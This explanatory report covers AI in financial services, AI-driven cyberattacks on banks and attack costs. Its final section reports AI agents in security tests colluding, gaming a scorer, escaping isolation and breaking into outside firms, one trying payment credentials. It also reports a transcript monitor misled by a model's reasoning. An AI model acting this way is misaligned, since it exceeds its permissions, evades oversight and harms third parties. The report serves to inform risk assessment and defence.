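# AI attacks on AI-managed financial systems, and how monitoring across institutions could detect coordinated manipulation

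## What do AI systems do in finance, and what counts as an attack on them?

Financial firms have let software make decisions for decades. A bank's computer declines a card payment that looks fraudulent, a lender's model turns an application into a credit score, and a broker's algorithm splits a large share order into small ones and times each one. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends this to harder tasks. An AI-managed system is any financial process in which an AI system makes or carries out decisions, whether or not a person approves each one. The ways such a system can fail, with or without an attacker, depend on the kind of AI it uses and on who can stop it.

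### How the systems work

The most common kind of AI in finance is classical machine learning. A developer gives a model many past cases with known outcomes, such as card payments that customers later reported as stolen, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those outcomes. The model then does one narrow job, such as scoring new payments or loan applications. Of the 352 financial firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 75% had at least piloted such models.

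A large language model (LLM) learns from a huge body of text and produces text in reply, so it cannot move money by itself. To make an AI agent, a developer connects the LLM to a program and gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a market-data feed, a trading account or a payment interface. The model writes which tool to use and with what values. The program carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next step. This loop runs until the agent finishes the task or hits a limit. How much damage a wrong step can do depends largely on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read an account may give bad advice, but if it can also send payments, it may empty the account.

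Reinforcement learning is a training method that need not involve language. A system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to prefer the actions that led to higher rewards. A bank might reward a trading algorithm for buying a block of shares below the day's average price. Over many trials, the algorithm settles on a pattern of order sizes and timings that nobody specified in advance. The designers choose the reward and find out by testing what behaviour it produces.

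### What the systems do, and who can overrule them

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a live list of waiting orders sorted by price. Suppose the highest bid for a share is £9.99 and the lowest offer is £10.01. A trader can buy at once for £10.01, or add a lower bid to the list and wait. The trader can cancel that bid before someone trades against it. Other traders and their algorithms use the waiting orders to estimate supply and demand.

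*AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body run by market participants, draws on discussions with the board's members. Members most often cited using AI to forecast prices or volumes, with a conventional algorithm then placing the orders. Some firms also let AI choose the exchange or split up an order. FMSB found no generative AI (the kind that produces text or other new content, including LLMs) in direct trading, and no fully autonomous trading system. Human traders can intervene, and before any order reaches the market, it must pass fixed limits on price, order size and total position that are separate from the AI.

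This is the industry's account of its own practice. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also said in a speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she cited the FMSB review as evidence, so the speech adds little independent confirmation.

Fraud checks leave much less room for human review, because a card payment has to go through in seconds. The bank sets thresholds for the model's risk score in advance. A payment with a low score passes, one with a high score fails, and for one in between the bank may question the customer or send the payment to an analyst. Staff can release a payment that the model blocked by mistake, but recovering money that it wrongly let through is much harder. Money-laundering checks are slower. The model typically raises an alert, and a human investigator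 decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. In the Cambridge sample, 57% of firms had at least piloted AI for fraud detection and 52% for checks on money laundering and customer identity.

Lending falls somewhere between the two. A model scores the applicant, and the lender's rules turn the score into an approval, a refusal or a referral to a human underwriter, who can override the model's recommendation. Under European Union data-protection law, applicants refused by a fully automated decision can generally ask for a person to reconsider it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 54% of firms were using or piloting AI in credit decisions.

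When a customer of bank A pays a customer of bank B, bank A confirms the payer's identity, checks the balance, screens the payment for fraud and deducts the money. It then sends a message through a payment system to bank B, which runs its own checks and credits the recipient. The banks settle what they owe each other, usually by moving balances between their accounts at the central bank, either payment by payment or later as a net sum. Each bank has detailed information about its own customer but very little about the other bank's.

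AI monitors payments at 62% of the fintechs (technology-led financial firms) in the Cambridge sample and 41% of the traditional institutions. Its use to start payments is newer. According to Breeden, consumers and merchants have so far mainly let agents recommend purchases, while people carry out the transactions. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes two products already on sale that let agents carry out transactions themselves. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions, and the broker Robinhood lets customers' agents trade. Robinhood's customers bear the losses, but the firm keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets customers set hard spending limits and provides a button that shuts the agent off.

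These controls help only when someone knows that an agent is acting. At the conference that American Banker covered, Chris Ward, who heads enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, described building working agents in about ten minutes. Ward doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish such an agent from a customer logging in.

Slightly more than half of both fintechs and traditional institutions in the Cambridge survey also use AI for cybersecurity. Firms now use the most capable LLMs to search their own software for weaknesses. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that the value of this work depends less on the model than on the tools and controls around it, which turn its output into something staff can check and act on. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that every manual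 step in fixing a weakness becomes riskier if AI also speeds up attackers, and it advised firms to consider automated defences.

Regulators want a named person to be accountable for the result, whether a human or an AI system took the action. The FCA expects human oversight, defined triggers for escalating problems, and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). But Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop to approve everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic.

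### Why half of firms use agents while traders call them far off

Press coverage of Breeden's speech, such as Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, reported the warning and noted that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. Less than five months later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders considered agentic trading "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

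Both can be true, because the 52% covers agents anywhere in the firm, not just in trading. A bank trying out a coding agent counts the same as one whose agents buy bonds. The figure comes from the Cambridge survey and adds the 29% of firms piloting agents to the 23% that had gone further. The sample also leans towards likely adopters. Participation was voluntary, firms rated themselves, 58% were fintechs and more than a third had fewer than 50 employees. Only about four in ten firms had at least piloted AI of any kind for trading and portfolio work.

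In October, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI use, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

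*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating banks' claims of AI adoption cautiously because the term has no clear definition. The Bank of England's stability report defines agentic systems as systems that carry out multi-step tasks "with limited human oversight". Most of the agents in the British survey recommend an action and leave the decision and its execution to a person, so many of them would not qualify under a strict reading of the Bank's definition.

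AI systems can make many financial decisions even when few of them are autonomous agents. The technology news site The Stack reported that in the 2024 edition of the British survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. For example, a fraud model that blocks a payment at a fixed threshold automates a decision, but it isn't an agent in any useful sense.

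Traders also have reason to be cautious because LLMs have traded badly. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which eight leading models each received $10,000 per round to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Over four rounds, the models together lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results showed a profit. Newer models have since replaced those contestants, so the losses are weak evidence about what agents could do today, but they help explain why professional firms kept people in charge of real money.

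People outside those firms can deploy AI traders without a risk committee's approval. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes using an AI coding agent to build a system that trades around the clock without supervision on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The same commentary relays an estimate that AI agents run more than 30% of the wallets on one such market, Polymarket. That figure comes third-hand from an analytics firm, and prediction markets are much smaller than stock and bond markets. Still, surveys of regulated institutions would not cover this kind of trader.

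### Four things that can go wrong

Breaking into a system means gaining access or control that its owner did not grant, for example by stealing an employee's login or exploiting a software flaw. The intruder does not have to fool the AI. Someone who controls a bank's payment software can send money without running the fraud model, or can switch the model off. A human attacker normally starts such a break-in, even if AI does much of the work. In principle, an AI agent pursuing some other goal could also break in without being told to.

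An attacker can mislead an AI system without breaking into it, by sending deceptive input of the kind the system normally processes. This could be a series of payments shaped to look ordinary, a forged news story, or a document with hidden instructions for the LLM that reads it, a technique called prompt injection. Such deception usually requires a human who stands to gain, though that person may leave the work to an AI agent. Bad data that nobody planted is an error rather than an attack, even though it can cause the same loss.

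Markets have a long history of such deception. Market manipulation means trading or spreading information to create a false price or a false impression of supply or demand. In one form, spoofing, a trader places orders they intend to cancel. For example, a trader who wants to sell a share with a best bid of £9.99 might place a very large bid at £9.98. Algorithms that treat this order as real demand raise their own bids to £10.02. The trader sells to them at that price, then cancels the large bid.

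A trading algorithm may learn to spoof without any human having thought of it. FMSB describes how a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded only for good execution, might learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps it trade. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, which is hard to apply to an algorithm that merely repeats what earned a reward.

AI traders can also manipulate prices together. People might program them to do so, but the harder case is tacit collusion, in which traders increase their joint profits by competing less, without any agreement or communication. For example, two market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a bond, each earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. If each firm's algorithm learns that a wide gap is profitable as long as the other firm's gap is also wide, customers pay more even though no human has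 conspired or planned an attack. FMSB argues that the risk is in principle no different from that of collusion between two human traders. A large difference for investigators, however, is that algorithms that learned separately leave none of the messages that human conspirators often leave.

Herding occurs when many traders act alike because they share information, models or rules, without any joint scheme. In one of FMSB's hypothetical cases, two dealers independently use reinforcement-learning agents to quote prices for corporate bonds. Both agents pull back in response to the same signal, and prices jump because few offers remain. Breeden worries about the same mechanism on a larger scale, with agents responding alike to one trigger and amplifying swings in a market already under stress. In the trading contests, different models given identical instructions made very different decisions.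 That is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence of what would happen if many firms ran the same model.

Only the first two are attacks in the ordinary sense, though collusion becomes one when someone designs it. Herding is unintended, but an attacker can trigger it. A forged headline that misleads a hundred honest agents could produce much the same burst of sell orders in the trading records as a hundred agents following a plan.

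## Can AI break into banks and payment systems?

AI models can now take over a simulated company network without human help, and criminals have used AI in break-ins at real financial firms. In the best-documented wave of attacks, in South Korea, the intruders stole a lot of customer data but little money, and investigators found no sign that they had reached customers' transaction data at the big banks. How much the simulation results should worry a bank depends on what the simulations leave out and how fast the bank can repair its software.

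### From single puzzles to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on 95 narrow hacking challenges. Each contains a planted flaw that the model must find and exploit to retrieve a hidden code. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports the scores from spring 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release, passed 68.6% of the expert-level challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% a few weeks later.

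These challenges test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, as an intruder must, AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The model starts inside a fictional company's network and has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords, until it can copy data from a protected database. A human expert would need about 14 to 20 hours, according to *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), another BIS publication.

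Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step. In later AISI tests, a newer version of it did so in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. But the network was small and had no defenders, so a model could set off any number of alarms without consequence.

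AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separate parts, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection against malicious software. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The model's goal was to gain administrator control over the research department's systems.

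On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve this range.

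The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. One of the Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI had planned. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on.

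On the other hand, AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the current results "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh's remark that the simulated network may even be more secure than many live ones.

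Neither of these ranges simulates a bank. An intruder with administrator access to a bank's computers would still have to find the payment software, learn how it works and get a transfer past the bank's limits and fraud checks before anyone noticed. AISI's results are strong evidence about whether AI can gain that access, but almost none about whether it could then get the transfer through.

### What an attack costs

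Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. At July 2026 cloud prices, this costs $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheap models such as DeepSeek.

The estimate assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, whether or not it is good enough to succeed. It also gives the cost per attempt, which has to be divided by the success rate to get the cost per success. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones, so each success would cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000. A cheap model that never succeeds has no cost per success. The estimate covers only computing, not the attacker's time or the work of moving stolen money out of reach.

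Costs have since fallen, even against harder targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. Its cost per token was less than a twentieth of the BIS figure for Mythos Preview. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. All of these sums are far less than a successful bank robbery could bring in, so cost is unlikely to hold attackers back.

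Limited access to the best models may hold them back for longer. Companies that sell these models can monitor customers and block accounts, but that doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because they have trailed the best closed models by four to six months. But when AISI measured the gap in July, it cautioned that it could not predict from the result whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps.

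A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Researchers can therefore measure an attack on one by how much money it takes. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. They gave AI agents simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models broke into 207 of the contracts and took about $550 million in simulated funds.

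The models may have read about many of those thefts in training, but they still took up to $4.6 million from contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. The researchers then tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, over the whole set cost $3,476, so the search barely paid for itself. Smart contracts are unusually easy targets, though, because their code is often public and a flaw in it can release the money directly.

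### How attackers have used AI so far

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it sorted 13,873 actions by purpose, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The most common purpose was to weaken security controls so that defenders wouldn't notice the intruder. The second most common was preparation, such as setting up the infrastructure for deceptive emails. Attackers used AI less often once they were inside a system, but this use was growing.

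Anthropic rated 33% of the account holders as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. It concluded that AI was letting less skilled people attempt whole attacks. The study is limited to Anthropic customers whom the company caught, and it does not single out attacks on banks. It counts what people tried to do with the model, so it is weak evidence of how often they got in. But it exposes a gap in the laboratory evidence, because attackers most often wanted help getting past defenders, which AISI's ranges hardly test.

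The first known case of AI agents hacking financial firms came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Within a week, at least seven institutions had reported breaches exposing the data of about 68,000 people. By 3 November, attackers had stolen about 473,000 records in 40 intrusions at 37 firms, according to VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn*, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap. They also took assets worth about 1 billion won ($750,000), mostly from small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic-finance firms and online investment platforms. No individual customer was known to have lost money.

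The attackers probed peripheral systems that employees, contractors and loan agents use, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). They probably also tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches. They entered a mobile system for staff at KB Kookmin Bank and a service for loan brokers at Shinhan Bank, where they exposed the data of more than 25,000 customers. They failed to reach customers' transaction data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*.

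There is good evidence that AI carried out some of these intrusions, but none for others. On a server the attackers had probably used, investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language AI tool that searches for weaknesses on its own. The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had run ARTEX with DeepSeek, GLM and Grok models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Later in October, regulators detected millions of scanning attempts, mostly from North Korean internet addresses. *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported officials' warning that attackers can disguise such addresses. Nobody has shown that one group or one tool was behind all 40 intrusions.

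In November, India's national cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026). These attacks come closer than the Korean data thefts to the harm that banks fear most. An attacker who can use a firm's own procedures to release money doesn't need to take over its payment system.

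Straiker, a security firm, said criminals had aimed AI agents at more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. The agents allegedly collected passwords and got into bank accounts with little human help. When the models refused a request, the attackers switched to ready-made attack code. But Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* stresses that the 400 are targets and that nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them. Straiker has not named the institutions, which makes its account hard to check.

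### Why one flaw can expose many banks

Thousands of banks run on the same operating systems, cloud services and free software components. Sharing them saves money, but it also lets an attacker who finds one flaw use it against many institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger to the financial system comes less from new kinds of attack than from AI finding and using the same weakness at many firms at nearly the same time.

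The Korean attacks are small examples. The brokerage Daishin lost the data of 38,490 customers through a system it shared with an outside partner. The cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb found an intruder in staff software from an outside supplier. If the flaw lay in that software, other firms using it could also be exposed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*.

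Finance has already experienced some of the effects of a shared failure, without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion. An attack would be harder to recover from, because the victims could not simply undo the last change or be sure that the intruder had left.

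Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised the same concern in an August letter to G20 finance ministers, written as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to global finance. He warned that AI-driven attacks could undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. He also urged firms to make sure they could rebuild critical systems on empty machines, or "bare metal", according to Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Like the IMF note, the letter is a warning about what could happen, not a description of an AI attack that has spread through the financial system.

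### The shrinking time to repair

According to the ESRB, delays between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack have protected banks until now. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells only the software's maker at first, often waiting as long as 90 days before making it public so the maker can write a repair, or patch. When the flaw becomes public, there is often no working attack yet, only a demonstration that one is possible. While attackers build one and adapt it to a particular victim, banks have time to test and install the patch.

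AI could shorten each of these delays. An attacker's model may find the flaw first, in which case no patch exists. Once the maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find where the flaw was. Specialists have long been able to do this, but slowly. According to the ESRB, the newest models can reportedly go through the whole process in well under a day.

Suppose a bank needs five days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to turn the patch into an attack, the bank will have installed it before they are ready. If they need 12 hours, the bank is exposed for four and a half days, and so is every other bank that received the patch at the same time and takes as long to install it. The ESRB calls such a period an unpatchable window.

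A bank can shorten the window by testing patches less, but regulators require much of that testing, and skipping it makes the bank more likely to install a patch that breaks its own payment system. Banks normally repair the worst flaws first and leave the minor ones, but this becomes riskier when AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The workload is also growing. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 newly published critical flaws a day after 1 April 2026, compared with 10 a day in 2022–25, though they caution that the number also reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws.

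Crisanto and colleagues give some evidence that attackers are gaining. Figures from the telecoms company Verizon show that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen passwords in 13%, the first time that software flaws were the most common route. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency had marked as critical, down from 38% the year before. Attackers also moved faster once inside, taking an average of 29 minutes to reach a second system, according to CrowdStrike, which sells defences against them.

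The ESRB's most dramatic claim, that AI can reliably turn a patch into an attack within hours, has weaker evidence behind it. ExploitGym, the test that comes closest to measuring this, gives a model proof that a particular flaw exists in real software and asks for a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 15. Even the best model failed on more than four in five flaws, but that is less reassuring for a bank with hundreds of flaws to repair than for a bank with one. The models that solved Zero Energy are also newer than those in this comparison.

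### How good are the reasons for calm?

Anyone can download and study a free software component or a public smart contract, but an outsider cannot do this with a bank's own payment software. Adrian and colleagues accept that AI is less effective against such custom-built systems. They also note that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code that few human attackers know how to read, and that the smaller vendors behind custom software can be slow to fix it. Custom software also runs on ordinary operating systems and networks, so keeping the code secret protects the software itself better than the systems around it, which fits what happened in South Korea.

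Sceptics also point out that ordinary precautions would have stopped many known attacks. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, attributes the apparent failures in the Korean cases to basic security lapses of the kind that US regulators keep naming. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from nine Mexican government agencies. Crisanto and colleagues note that patching, changing passwords and dividing up the networks could have closed many of the agencies' security gaps.

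This is good evidence that defence is still possible, but weaker evidence that banks will manage it. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, three of the largest Korean banks, spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security last year, and the attackers got into all three. In mid-October, regulators published the results of an emergency check in which most financial firms had rated their own defences adequate. Two weeks later, Daishin, Bithumb and the asset manager Mirae reported breaches. AI lets attackers try every neglected side system at every firm with little effort, so lapses that once went unnoticed for years are now more likely to cause harm.

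Defenders have the same tools. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access to it. The internet company Cloudflare used the model to find about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, about 400 of them serious. Hugging Face, an AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into during a test, used AI to analyse 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

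Aldasoro and colleagues doubt that this puts defenders on equal terms with attackers. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Banks also face limits that criminals ignore. Korean banks must keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which makes it harder to use AI in defence, and the authorities are considering relaxing the rules. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview mainly to US organisations, and a US export order in June cut off foreign users of its newer models for almost three weeks. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, and defenders to have it in the long term, once they have used the same models to clean up old code. Its long-term forecast is based on experience with earlier technologies, and AI may not follow the same pattern.

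Small firms may bear most of the cost in the meantime. In July, the ESRB described three scenarios, without saying how likely they were. In the mildest, criminals concentrate on small banks and cryptocurrency firms, some of which fail, while larger banks absorb their losses. The Korean thefts have so far followed this pattern on a much smaller scale, with large banks losing data and small firms losing money.

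### Faster versions of the old rules

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed how financial authorities responded to Mythos Preview, from Australia to the United States. Few had written new rules about AI attacks. Most told firms to do what existing rules required, only faster: patch software, limit who can reach which system, and practise recovering from a successful attack. British industry guidance expects repair times to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

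The authorities have responded mostly by changing how they check on firms. Germany's regulator, BaFin, set up a division for short, targeted inspections because full reviews are too slow to keep up. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their controls on the assumption that attackers work at machine speed, and it is developing a new test of how well banks recover. The European Central Bank wrote to bank chief executives, treating the matter as one for the board, not just the IT department. Where firms run their own AI agents, Crisanto and colleagues suggest adding a list of every agent, a log of its actions, limits on its tools, human approval for high-impact steps and a reliable way to stop it.

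There is a sensible case for this approach, because the known attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses and new rules would take years to write. But rules that apply to one bank at a time do little about a flaw in software that all banks use. The ESRB argues that no existing framework is adequate for such flaws, and that AI companies, software makers, banks and authorities would have to act together. The United States has taken a step toward this with Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates efforts to find and patch flaws across critical infrastructure, including banks. Elsewhere, joint work mostly consists of task forces and shared attack warnings.

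South Korea has gone furthest in checking whether firms follow existing rules. After the autumn's breaches, its authorities announced a security review of more than 580 financial institutions, covering management as well as technology. Firms must fix any weakness at once, and those that suffer another intrusion after the review face severe penalties. Chief executives will be personally liable in cases of serious mismanagement.

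## Would an AI attack a financial firm without being told to?

In South Korea, criminals apparently chose to attack financial firms and used AI to do it. An AI agent might also attack a firm without being told to, because that would help it reach another goal. The closest evidence comes from security tests in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside companies that were not their assigned targets. The models were solving hacking exercises, not managing money, so how much a bank should worry depends on why they went further than their tasks required.

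### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July when the company ran ExploitGym, the test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, and meant each agent to work alone without internet access. But the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its internal messaging platform. They also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

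Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and sought data at Hugging Face that might show how it worked.

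The agents gained nothing from this. According to OpenAI, many had found the correct answer days earlier but believed the scorer would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents mostly knew that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined because they thought the attack would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

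The investigators behind these findings had six days for an enormous volume of text, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI has since locked away the research model, paused some training and isolated its tests more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of its advanced models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

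### Anthropic, Meta and a shared faulty test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Each model had to find a hidden code in a fictional company's network. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by the security company Irregular had left the models connected to the internet.

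Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model got into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. The first two organisations that Anthropic made contact with had not noticed the intrusions.

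The Mythos 5 run came closest to financial crime. The model was trying to get a phone number to register an email address. Anthropic later reported in an assessment that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Both attempts failed, and it found a free alternative. Nobody had asked the model to obtain money, but money would have helped with its task. This is a single run, but it shows how an agent with no financial goal can try to get into a payment account.

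Anthropic also changed its explanation in the later assessment. In July, it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own carried on in most of its reruns.

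In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might do it less often in a real system.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since improved its monitoring and set security requirements for outside testers. In August, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in test runs that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors did well, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning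 that nothing was real. A bank could make the same mistake if it relies on an agent's own explanations to check the agent's conduct.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a security test, according to a letter to Meta from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

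Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures about its tests to one scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a fictional company reach a sensitive database. The company's invented name matched a real web domain. After working on the problem with one customer, Irregular reviewed its logs and found that the scenario had affected a few customers. OpenAI has confirmed that its models were also in a misconfigured Irregular test. Irregular disabled the scenario and is expanding human review of model behaviour. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Because the disclosures share a scenario, the Meta case adds little independent evidence about how often models overreach, but it does suggest that more than one company's models can do so.

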